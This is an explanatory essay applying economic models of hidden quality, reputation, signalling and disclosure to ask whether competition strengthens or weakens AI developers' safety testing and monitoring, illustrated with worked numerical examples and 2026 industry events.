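# How competition affects safety investment and monitoring among AI developers whose diligence cannot be observed

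## What it means that diligence cannot be observed

Companies that build advanced AI systems spend money and time on making them safe. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, build filters that block harmful requests, and monitor how the models behave in use. *Diligence* is the costly care, not directly visible to outsiders, that a developer puts into building, testing and monitoring an AI system. Competition could encourage diligence if customers prefer safer products, or discourage it if a rival can launch while a careful company is still testing. Which happens depends a great deal on whether outsiders can tell careful developers from careless ones.

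Suppose two developers, A and B, release comparable models in the same month. Each publishes a long safety report that includes a table of test results and concludes that the risk is low. A's staff spent months on the tests, tried hard to make the model behave dangerously, and fixed the problems they found. B's staff ran the easiest version of each test once and stopped when the results looked fine.

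### What outsiders can infer

A customer who reads two developers' safety reports learns very little about which one did the work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a list of what a reader needs in order to judge a test for chemical or biological weapons risk. None of the three reports gave a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the result that would have overturned the conclusion. One omission hid a difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI's report gave its new model o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's maker ran a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. These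 three companies were among the more open at the time, and some others published no report for their main models.

A wider sample gives a similar result. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from published model documentation and evaluation reports, and rated only 26.3% of the safety claims as well supported. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld its bad findings. A sensible customer therefore relies on the share of careful developers in the industry, written μ. If 60% of developers are careful, the customer should be about 60% confident that A is careful, and equally confident about B.

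A rival knows more because its engineers know what good testing costs and can probe the public product expertly. But it can't probe the leading companies' internal systems, which are more capable than anything those companies sell, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The time between a developer's change of conduct and its rivals' learning of it is the *detection lag*. The formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a similar delay between when a firm develops internal capabilities and when they become visible. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks a slowdown build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The model concerns speed, but a cut in testing is presumably at least as hard to spot.

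A regulator can ask for documents, or for the model itself. A 2026 US executive order provides for government review of powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rules are not public, so a customer who hears that a model was reviewed doesn't know what it had to pass. An official with access to a finished model also learns more about the model than about how carefully it was developed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers still have limited information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks.

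### Hidden type and hidden action

Outsiders don't know whether A and B are the kind of companies that are willing to put time and money into care at all, which economists call a hidden *type*. They also don't know how much care each company is taking now, which is a hidden *action*. These are separate facts, because a developer with an excellent safety culture can still skip a round of tests in the month when a rival is about to launch.

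Hidden types lead to *adverse selection*, the loss of good sellers or members because others cannot tell them from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues see this danger in AI because responsible developers have higher internal costs, while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. Hidden actions lead to *moral hazard*, the temptation to take less care when nobody observes it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives the textbook example of an employee who puts in little effort because the workplace has no system for monitoring it.

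The remedy depends on whether a developer's type or its actions are hidden. If type is hidden, one convincing demonstration may be enough, because a company's character changes slowly. If actions are hidden, a certificate from January is weak evidence about testing in June, so somebody has to keep checking, or bad outcomes have to hurt the developer enough that it takes care even when unwatched. Competition also affects the two differently. It can change μ by driving careful developers out or drawing them in, and it can change how hard a given developer tries without changing μ.

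### When an observable act counts as a signal

A *signal* is an observable act, and it shows diligence only if careless developers find it not worth copying. A report that concludes "low risk" does not show diligence, because a careless developer can write one in a few weeks.

Suppose instead that a developer can open its internal logs to inspectors. This costs $1 million in staff time, and customers will pay $5 million more to a developer they believe is careful. A has clean logs, so it opens them and gains $4 million. B expects inspectors to find problems that would cost it a further $10 million. Opening its logs would leave it $6 million worse off, so it keeps them closed. Customers can now tell the two apart. This is a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which careful and careless developers act differently.

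If inspectors can read only what the developer gives them, B expects to lose just $1 million from their findings. Its total cost drops to $2 million, so it opens its logs too. Customers who see both companies do this return to their earlier belief, μ. At μ = 0.6 they pay a premium of about $3 million, and both companies still come out ahead by opening their logs, as long as customers assume that any company that refuses is careless. Both companies appear transparent, but customers can't tell from the inspections which one is careful. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which careful and careless developers act alike.

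### What a clean record is worth

Perhaps customers could ignore reports and just wait to see who has accidents. This works badly when accidents are rare. Say a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year and a careless one has a 3% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer is careful after one year without an accident is

μ × 0.99 / (μ × 0.99 + (1 − μ) × 0.97).

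With μ = 0.6 this comes to 60.5%, so a clean year raises the customer's belief by only half a percentage point. Ten clean years raise it to about 65%, and it takes 88 to reach 90%. A single accident lowers it from 60% to 33%. Clean years change the belief so little because accidents are rare. If the yearly chances were 10% and 30%, with the same threefold difference between the companies, ten clean years would raise it to about 95%.

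The calculation also assumes that every accident is found and disclosed. Suppose instead that a careful developer finds and discloses 90% of its accidents and a careless one only 20%. The yearly chance of a disclosed accident is then 0.9% for the careful developer and 0.6% for the careless one, so a disclosed accident becomes evidence of care. It raises the belief that the developer is careful from 60% to 69%, while a year without one lowers that belief very slightly.

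Those numbers are invented, but the problem is real. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For those eleven months, that part of the company's public record showed no problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, nonetheless counted the report containing this disclosure as moderately good news about the company, presuming that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. That seems right, but it depends heavily on a presumption that a reader can't check from the report.

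### Who does the watching

*Own monitoring* is a developer's checking of its own systems. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company extended its monitoring to most internal use of its AI agents. The people who do this checking have the best access to the systems. But own monitoring is itself part of diligence, so outsiders can't see how well a developer does it, and a developer that checks less will also find fewer problems.

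In *peer monitoring*, developers check their rivals' conduct. Rivals have the expertise to do this and a motive, since a competitor that takes shortcuts may pull ahead. But they also have a motive to exaggerate the problems they find, and the inspected company has trade secrets to protect. Formal peer monitoring barely exists in AI. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company and police each other through it.

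One company's disclosure already prompts another to check itself, though this is weaker than one company inspecting another. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI had not inspected Anthropic, but its disclosure led Anthropic to monitor itself.

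*External audit* is checking by a third party, such as an evaluator, auditor or regulator. An auditor can see material that customers can't. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, an unredacted version of its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by a model, and METR (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. An auditor can also review revisions to a report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic report from that month. It expected the company to update the public version, and promised a further review if the update contained anything that materially affected METR's opinions.

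The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, relies on the companies' monitoring of themselves and on external audit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly about standards, but none of the layers involves inspection by a rival. An analysis of competition should treat these kinds of monitoring separately, because a developer under pressure might well spend less on monitoring itself and more on monitoring its rivals.

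### Three meanings of "more competition"

"More competition" can mean more firms, closer substitutes, or a larger reward for being first, and a market can have one of these without the others. Ten developers that each serve a separate niche compete little with one another. Two developers with nearly identical products may compete for every customer, without either caring much who launched first. Two developers may also sell quite different products today while racing for a breakthrough that would give the winner most of the future market.

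Different kinds of competition also affect diligence in different ways. When there are more firms, each has a smaller stake in the industry's shared reputation, and there are more rivals to monitor. When products are closer substitutes, customers switch over small differences, so they reward care if they can see it and a lower price if they can't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies this kind of product-market competition among the downstream firms that build on a provider's model. When the reward for being first is larger, a developer stands to lose more by spending time on testing. How much more depends on *decisiveness*, which is how much a small lead raises a developer's chance of winning.

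*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of the prize for arriving first from the effect of the number of labs. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs cross the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Removing the contest for the prize while keeping three labs closes most of the gap in catastrophe risk between these two cases. Adding labs makes each one race harder if total danger at a given research effort stays fixed as labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down even as total risk rises.

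Models, experiments and industry histories give different results on how competition affects safety, partly because they vary different factors. Competition will usually look bad for safety in a race with a huge prize and better in a market where customers notice accidents and bear the losses, and both results can be correct.

### Why full information would not be enough

In Gan's model, labs go too fast even though no diligence is hidden (safety effort is fixed), because each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on parties other than the one who decides. Externalities lead companies to spend too little on safety even when everyone can see what they spend. Safety research also benefits competitors, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) names these spillovers, together with high upfront costs, as conditions for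 underinvestment.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued early on, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), that competition makes this worse. A company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its own position in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. They may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, because the companies would all be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by not doing so. The argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues grant may not exist. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe much the same pressure, in which companies that delay a release for extra testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

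Askell and colleagues put the choice in terms of p, the probability a developer gives to its rival taking care. Taking care is rational when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where *a* is the payoff if both take care, *b* if only this developer does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1. Then carelessness wins whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and perfect information about the rival changes nothing in a single round. Over many rounds a developer could answer neglect with neglect, which helps, but only if it can see the neglect.

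Suppose that liability law or lost customers cut the payoff for being the only careless developer from 4 to 2. Care is then the better choice whenever p is above one half, so a developer's decision depends on how much it trusts its rival. Askell and colleagues concede that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping its promise to take care. A developer that can't observe its rival's diligence has little to base p on except μ, the share of careful developers. With these payoffs, it keeps testing if μ is 0.6 and stops if μ is 0.4.

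## A market in which buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones

When customers can judge an AI developer only by μ, the share of careful developers, careful and careless developers sell at the same price. If that price doesn't cover the cost of diligence, a careful developer must cut back on care or leave the market, and either choice makes the average product worse.

### Akerlof's argument

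Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described this problem in the used-car market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners know from experience whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on sale. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars still on sale, so buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars withdraw theirs too.

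In Akerlof's numerical example the whole market disappears. Quality runs from 0 to 2, with every level equally common. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so a sale could leave both sides better off. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on sale is 0.5, and the average car is worth 0.75 to a buyer. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will not pay 1. At any other price, too, the average car on sale is worth at most three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no car sells. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its account of that year's economics prize, called Akerlof's article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

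The argument applies to AI developers because a developer that tests thoroughly bears the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Its testing slightly raises the average quality of the industry, which raises what customers will pay every developer. Akerlof also pointed out that the cost of dishonest selling includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the losses of the customers it cheats.

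A used car's quality is fixed by the time its owner sells it, while an AI developer can change how much care it takes. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. Brand names work because a disappointed customer can stop buying, so they depend on repeat business. (Developers can also try to prove their care with signals, such as audits.)

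### How the number of firms matters

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens as firms join such a market. A careful AI service is worth 95 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply. A careless one is worth 55 and costs 50. N firms charge 70 and share the buyers equally. Buyers take any other price as a sign of carelessness. Each firm is careful with probability μ, which buyers know.

At a price of 70, careful firms break even and careless firms make 20 on every buyer. A buyer expects a service worth 95μ + 55(1 − μ), or 55 + 40μ, which is at least 70 only if μ is at least 0.375. Below this share, nobody buys at 70, and careful firms can't sell for less without losing money.

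A careless firm also has the option of charging less and letting buyers conclude that it is careless. Buyers who pay 70 expect to come out ahead by 40μ − 15. To beat that with a service worth 55, the careless firm has to charge slightly less than 70 − 40μ. It then wins every buyer and makes about 20 − 40μ on each, where before it made 20 on one buyer in N. Undercutting pays if

20 − 40μ > 20/N, which means μ < 0.5(1 − 1/N).

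Careful firms stay in the market only if buyers are willing to pay 70 and no careless firm wants to undercut.

| Number of firms | μ at which buyers will pay 70 | μ below which undercutting pays | μ needed to keep careful firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In a market where μ is 0.42 and there are five firms, a careless firm earns 4 per buyer in the market by charging 70 and would earn about 3.2 by undercutting, so it keeps its price at 70. With ten firms, it would earn only 2 at that price, so it cuts its price to about 53 and takes every customer. The other careless firms have to follow, the price falls towards 50, and careful firms can't cover their costs. This is more likely with more firms because each careless firm has a smaller share of the high-priced market to lose by undercutting.

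Buyers gain from this price war. Their average surplus was 1.8 at μ = 0.42 and a price of 70, and it rises to 5 when they buy a careless service at 50. The careless firms lose the large margins they made while buyers couldn't tell them apart from careful ones. Total value per buyer falls from 13.4 to 5, not counting any harm to third parties that diligence would have prevented. Customers therefore may not resist a price war that removes the careful firms, especially if most of the danger falls on other people.

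The example assumes that one firm can serve the whole market. A developer short of computing capacity would gain less from undercutting. The thresholds also depend on how buyers interpret unusual prices. Buyers have good reason to distrust a price below 70, since a careful firm would lose money on it, but less reason to distrust a higher one. If buyers expected a price of 80 and distrusted all others, five firms could all charge 80, provided μ was at least 0.625. If buyers distrusted every seller at every price, only careless firms would sell, at 50, however many careful firms had been ready to enter. All of these outcomes are equilibria, and costs alone don't determine which one a market reaches.

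### When firms choose how careful to be

In the example, firms are careful or careless by nature. Suppose instead that every firm can choose. A careful firm makes a profit of R each period after paying for diligence, which costs k. If it skips diligence for one period it saves k, but there is a chance d that someone exposes the carelessness and the business ends. The discount factor δ is the value today of one dollar of profit next period. Future profits of R per period are then worth δR/(1 − δ) today, and care pays if

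dδR/(1 − δ) ≥ k.

Suppose carelessness saves a firm 20 now (k) and has a 0.1 chance of being exposed (d), and the firm's discount factor is 0.9 (δ). If the firm earns R per period, its future business is worth 9R. A careless firm loses that business if exposed, so care is profitable only if R is at least 22.2, which puts about 200 of future profit at stake. If competition cuts R to 15, only 135 is at stake, and care is no longer profitable unless the chance of exposure rises to about 0.148.

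Competition might well raise that chance, for example if rivals test one another's products and publish the failures. But here the chance would have to rise by about half to offset a one-third fall in profit. Giving future profit less weight has a similar effect to lowering it. If δ is 0.8, perhaps because the firm expects a competitor's product to replace its own soon, R has to be 50.

The condition is much harder to meet when accidents are rare. In the previous section, the yearly accident risk was 1% for a careful developer and 3% for a careless one, so carelessness adds only two percentage points to the risk of being caught. If any serious accident ends the business and the other numbers stay the same, R must be about 121, or six times the cost of diligence.

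A firm that loses its reputation after being exposed can sometimes close and start again under another name. If it expects to recover half of its future profits that way, the required R in the original example doubles to 44.4. *Incentives and reputation when names can be replaced* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) finds that the overall effect of this option is ambiguous. It generally weakens incentives because firms can avoid punishment, but sometimes a new name is the only thing that can give a firm with a bad reputation a reason to try. Starting again would probably be harder for a frontier AI developer than for a small software company, because the AI developer's staff, investors and computing contracts are easy to recognise.

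### The profit margin that care needs

The condition above is a simple version of an argument by Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They made the most favourable assumption about information, that customers talk to one another freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all of them in the next period. Even so, a firm that sells at cost has no reason to keep its promises, because it makes no profit on the future sales it would lose. Customers therefore have to pay a premium over cost, which Klein and Leffler compared to protection money. Since exposure is certain in their model (d = 1), the premium can be small. With k = 20 and δ = 0.9 it is about 2.2 per period, a tenth of what the firm needs when it has one chance in ten of being caught.

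A premium like this should attract new firms, but Klein and Leffler argued that they won't undercut the price. Customers who know the industry's costs will refuse a lower price, because they can work out that a firm charging it would do better to cheat. New firms therefore compete by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive shop built around the firm's name. In the example with d = 0.1, a firm could spend 200 on its brand before its first sale, earn only a normal return on that money, and still have 200 to lose. Entry can therefore leave diligence unharmed as long as it doesn't push down the price. For an AI developer, the cost of training a model that nobody else would buy might count as such an investment, while chips it could resell to a rival would count for much less.

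The argument also fails if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, because the firm then has nothing to lose and will cheat. Customers foresee this and won't pay the premium in the last period, so the firm has no reason to take care in the period before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler noted that the premium can still work if customers know only that the firm will close some day.

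Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, attacked the assumption that customers will refuse a cheap offer. In that model, customers learn each firm's quality at the end of every period, and a firm that has ever supplied low quality earns nothing afterwards. If market shares are steady, the lowest price that makes care worthwhile is

p\* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ)(c_H − c_L),

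where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low quality. With costs of 70 and 50 and δ = 0.9, this comes to 72.2. If a firm's number of customers varies, so that its busiest period brings twice the average, the premium doubles and the price becomes 74.4, because a busy period is the best time to cheat.

Suppose that every firm charges 72.2 and one drops its price to 71 for a single period. Cheating would save it 20 per customer at either price, so the discount doesn't make cheating more attractive. The firm stays honest to protect its future profit, which grows if the new customers stay and pay 72.2 later. Sensible customers should therefore trust the offer and accept it. But every other firm has the same reason to cut its price, so the price of 72.2 can't last, and at any lower price firms' future profits are too small to deter cheating. In Kranton's model, high quality can't survive unless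 firms restrain price competition, for example through a tacit agreement or a professional association.

This happens only if the price cut brings a large and lasting gain in market share and doesn't make that share more erratic. If customers leave as soon as the discount ends, no firm gains by offering it. The danger is therefore greatest where a low introductory price wins customers who then find it hard to switch. A business that builds its own software around one developer's model could be such a customer.

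Kranton found little evidence from actual markets, though most of it pointed the same way. Rose's 1990 study of US airlines found that more profitable carriers had better safety records, and that the link was strongest among small carriers. Kwoka's 1984 study found that advertising lowered both the price and quality of optometrists' services. The airline result fits the theory, but bad management could also make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

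### Customers who can leave

In the arguments so far, competition helps diligence only by raising the chance of exposure. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) gives another reason why it might help. In its model, some firms never make an effort, and the others choose in each period whether to. Customers cannot observe a firm's type or its effort. They see only whether their own purchase turned out well, and even a firm that tries hard sometimes disappoints them.

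A monopolist in this situation eventually gets lazy. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm gets good results 90% of the time if it tries and 60% of the time if it doesn't, and that customers have become 99% sure that the monopolist tries. A bad result lowers their confidence only to 96%. They put it down to bad luck and go on paying almost the same price. The firm realises that its good reputation keeps bad results from costing it much, so it stops trying.

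Under competition, that small loss of confidence can lose the firm a customer's whole business. A customer who is 96% sure of one firm and over 99% sure of a rival with an unbroken record will switch if the rival offers the same service at the same price. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers abandon a firm that cheats them, whereas in Hörner's model customers leave because competition gives them a better option.

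Firms in this model still need a profit margin. New firms start by charging less than even a careless service costs to supply, and they make up the loss later with prices that rise as their record lengthens. In the simplest version of the model, the margin over cost eventually settles at

k × ((1 − δ)/δ) ÷ ((a − b)/a),

where *a* is the chance of a good result with effort and *b* the chance without it. With δ = 0.9 and chances of 90% and 60%, the margin is a third of the cost of effort. With accident risks of 1% and 3%, the margin has to be 5.5 times the cost. The theories therefore agree that firms need something to lose. They disagree about whether competition takes it away, and much of that depends on how customers interpret a price cut. In Hörner's equilibrium they take it as a sign that the firm has stopped trying, which is the belief that Kranton found unreasonable when a discount can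 win lasting customers.

A higher share of careful firms, μ, helps careful firms survive in the lemons example, but in Hörner's model it can weaken their reason to stay careful. When Hörner allowed new firms to enter, effort survived only if its cost was below a limit that falls as the share of good firms among the entrants grows. If most entrants are good, customers can get fairly reliable service from them cheaply. Established firms then have to keep their prices low, and may no longer earn enough to make effort worthwhile.

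Hörner acknowledged that the result breaks down easily. If switching is costly, customers won't leave over a small loss of confidence. Competition is also unlikely to help when customers are poorly informed or firms have little control over quality. The model has many equilibria, and in some of them customers forgive a bad result in return for a discount, which makes effort harder to sustain. The strict equilibrium also harms good firms, because if effort fails 10% of the time, one in ten of the firms that try loses all its customers each period.

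These conditions suggest that competition should discipline an AI developer more for failures that customers notice every week, such as wrong answers or outages, than for a rare catastrophic failure. A few expert customers can help the rest. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends the argument to one-off sales, where firms may keep quality up because they fear losing the customers who can recognise it. In the lemons example, if half the buyers could tell a careful service from a careless one, a price of 90 would be just high enough for careful firms to earn as much as careless ones. Careful firms would earn 20 on every buyer, and careless firms would earn 40 on the half who couldn't tell. Business customers who monitor their suppliers might act as the informed buyers in the AI market.

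### Some competition or a lot of it

Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, showed that more competition can either strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to take care. A firm takes care if carelessness would save it less than a bad reputation would lose it in future profits. More competition reduces the saving, because the firm sells less. It also reduces future profits under either reputation, so the overall effect depends on how much each of the three falls.

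In an example calculated with Bar-Isaac's formulas, a firm can supply quality 1 or quality 0.7, diligence costs 0.2 per unit, and the firm's rivals always supply quality 1. The products are otherwise identical. With a discount factor of 0.7, the firm takes care only if it has one, two or three rivals. Without rivals, losing its reputation would cut its profit by only 23%, because customers have no other supplier. With two rivals, the loss is 61%. With ten rivals, a bad reputation would put the firm out of business, but even a good reputation earns it so little that it gains more by saving the cost of diligence now.

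The specific numbers of rivals do not carry over to AI, since other values would give other cut-offs and some would give no range in which competition helps. In general, enough competition always destroys the incentive in this model, but a moderate amount can strengthen it. Bar-Isaac assumed that customers learn nothing from how much a firm chooses to sell. This rules out the strategy Klein and Leffler relied on, in which customers refuse an offer if its price seems too low.

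### An experiment with bad AI systems

All these models assume that buyers reason well about sellers they can't tell apart. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI market. They recruited 330 participants online, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants earned about ten cents for each correct answer and learned after every decision whether it had been right.

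The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and how much participants could see about them. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, but a third of the bad systems carried a high score. The rest saw both accuracy and the quality of the training data, which together identified every good system. The researchers tested this full disclosure only with nine bad systems, and with 30 participants rather than the 50 in each of the other groups. A new set of ten systems appeared after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and stay with it.

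With no label or only the accuracy label, participants handed over about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. As bad systems became more common, the good ones lost potential customers even though their quality hadn't changed, which is the demand side of Akerlof's argument.

Demand fell much less than it should have, though. With nine bad systems, one picked at random was right only 22.5% of the time, while earlier studies suggested that people get 50% to 60% of such questions right on their own. Participants who saw no labels overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates hardly improved over the 30 rounds. This is a problem for the lemons example above, which assumes that buyers know μ. If real customers overestimate how many developers are careless, careful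 ones could fail in a market that ought to support them. If customers underestimate it, careless developers will keep selling for longer than the theory predicts.

The accuracy label changed which AI systems people chose but not how often they used AI. It reduced the odds of picking a bad system by about 90% when three were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. Participants with the label got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but there was no clear gain when nine were. Even a rough label can therefore shift customers from bad sellers to good ones, though it helps least when bad sellers are most common, which is when buyers most need it.

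Under full disclosure, participants handed over 57.7% of decisions, compared with roughly a third when they had the same nine bad systems and less information. They still made more than 40% of the decisions themselves, even though they could now pick a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A careful developer that proved its quality might therefore win fewer customers than the models predict.

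The experiment can't show whether competition drives careful developers out, because its simulated sellers never changed their prices or quality and never left the market. It also provides very little evidence about severe harm. Participants could recognize a bad system because it was wrong most of the time, and they learned of each mistake at once and lost ten cents for it. A carelessly tested AI model may work as well as a carefully tested one almost every day, until a rare failure hurts people who never chose to use it. Erlei and colleagues didn't test safety, and they warn that if bad systems were unsafe rather than inaccurate, users might underestimate the risks even under full disclosure.

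## Signals of care: the evaluators and audits that AI developers accepted in 2026

A careful developer that earns no more than a careless one has good reason to prove that it is careful. In autumn 2026, the largest AI companies took several steps that looked like attempts to prove this. Anthropic gave outside evaluators laptops and office space, OpenAI made agreements with four research organisations, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. How much outsiders can learn from these steps depends on whether a careless company would also have found them worthwhile.

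### What makes an act too costly to copy

Let V be the extra profit a developer makes if customers take it for careful. An observable act separates careful from careless developers if

cost to a careful developer < V, and
cost to a careless developer > V.

The act distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if it costs a careful developer less than V and a careless one more than V. Otherwise, either nobody performs it or everybody does. Even a very expensive act can therefore show nothing about a developer's care. For example, a $3 million campaign advertising a developer's safety record costs the same whether or not the record is good.

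The earlier example of opening logs took it for granted that inspectors would find a careless developer's problems. Suppose instead that an audit leads to a damaging report with probability q, which costs the developer the $5 million premium (V) and another $10 million in lost business. Hosting the auditor still costs $1 million, so the developer's expected gain from accepting the audit, in millions of dollars, is

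(1 − q) × 5 − q × 10 − 1 = 4 − 15q.

This is positive when q is below about 27%. The audit separates careful developers from careless ones if the chance of a damaging report is below that threshold for careful developers and above it for careless ones. With a hosting cost of *a* and a further loss of L, the threshold is (V − a)/(V + L).

For a careless developer, q is the product of several chances. Suppose an auditor has a 70% chance of looking in the right place, an 80% chance of recognising the problem there, and a 60% chance of having the right to publish it. Then q is about 34%, and the careless developer should refuse the audit. If the chance of having the right to publish falls to 40%, q is about 22%, and the developer should accept. A small change in the publication rules can therefore determine whether outsiders learn anything from an audit.

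Competition can raise both V and L, because when customers can easily switch, a developer gains more by looking careful and loses more if an auditor exposes it. If both double, to 10 and 20, the threshold rises only from 27% to 30%. But if V rises to 20 while L stays at 10, the threshold rises to 63%, and an audit has to be far more accurate to keep careless developers away. V could rise alone if a developer needs a good reputation for one big event, such as a sale of shares, and expects any bad news to arrive afterwards.

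The period an audit covers also matters, because care is a hidden action, which a developer can change, as well as a hidden type. If diligence costs $2 million a month, a careless developer can behave carefully through a six-week audit for $3 million and still profit from a $5 million premium. Doing so for four months would cost $8 million, more than the premium is worth. An auditor who reads old records makes this harder, since the developer can't go back and run the tests it skipped.

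Unlike an audit, a promise burdens its maker only if it is broken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this kind of signal, which international relations scholars call "tying hands", as a way for the United States to reassure other countries about powerful AI. The penalty for breaking the promise must exceed what even an aggressive state would gain by breaking it, or that state will promise restraint and wait for a chance to break its word. The paper also notes that intentions change, so a government's sincere promise may not bind later leaders. Both problems apply to companies, where executives and safety staff can leave at short notice.

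### Why silence should give careless developers away

In theory, careful developers shouldn't need elaborate signals. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, argued that if sellers can prove their quality for free, almost all of them will.

Suppose experts recommend 100 safety tests, and four developers have run 90, 70, 50 and 30 of them. Customers pay a developer $100,000 for each test they believe it has run. If no developer publishes its records, customers assume the average, 60, and pay each one $6 million. The developer with 90 can get $9 million by publishing, so it does. The average among the silent developers is now 50, so the developer with 70 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 40, and the developer with 50 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer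 has run 30 tests, even if it stays silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Disclosure stops early if it is costly. If publishing costs $1.5 million, the developer with 50 tests stays silent, because it would net $3.5 million by publishing and gets $4 million by staying silent alongside the developer with 30. At a cost of $2.5 million, only the best developer publishes. The worst developer benefits because others may now be silent on account of the cost, so its own silence no longer shows that it ran the fewest tests.

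Unravelling also requires claims that customers can verify, because a careless developer would otherwise say that it had run 90 tests too. Customers must also notice when a developer discloses nothing and draw the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or hide a number and another had to guess it. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers weren't suspicious enough of those who hid them. AI customers face a harder version of this game, because they often don't know which test results exist.

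Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risks of disclosure as the reason for bringing in outsiders. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and have them publish evidence and conclusions. This reduces the risks of disclosure and, if readers trust the evaluator, also gives them independent verification of the company's safety claims.

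### Whether competition brings out more disclosure

Jin's *Competition and Disclosure Incentives* (2005) found that US health maintenance organisations were less likely to disclose their quality in highly competitive markets, after allowing for differences in cost and demand. These insurance plans, which provide care through their own networks of doctors, could choose to have an outside body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, assess their quality. Competition might be expected to encourage disclosure, since customers can leave a company that doesn't disclose only if they have somewhere else to go. But plans seemed to use disclosure to stand out from their competitors, which is harder if the competitors can disclose too.

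Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of developers are careful and that proving it costs $4 million. A developer that is the only one to prove its care earns an extra $12 million from safety-minded customers. If two or more prove it, they cut their prices until that extra income is gone. With two developers, a careful one has a 40% chance of facing a careless rival, so proof brings in $4.8 million on average and every careful developer pays for it. With three or more, proof is worth its cost only if some careful developers go without it.

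| Number of developers | Share of careful developers that prove it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 81% |
| 10 | 19% | 70% |

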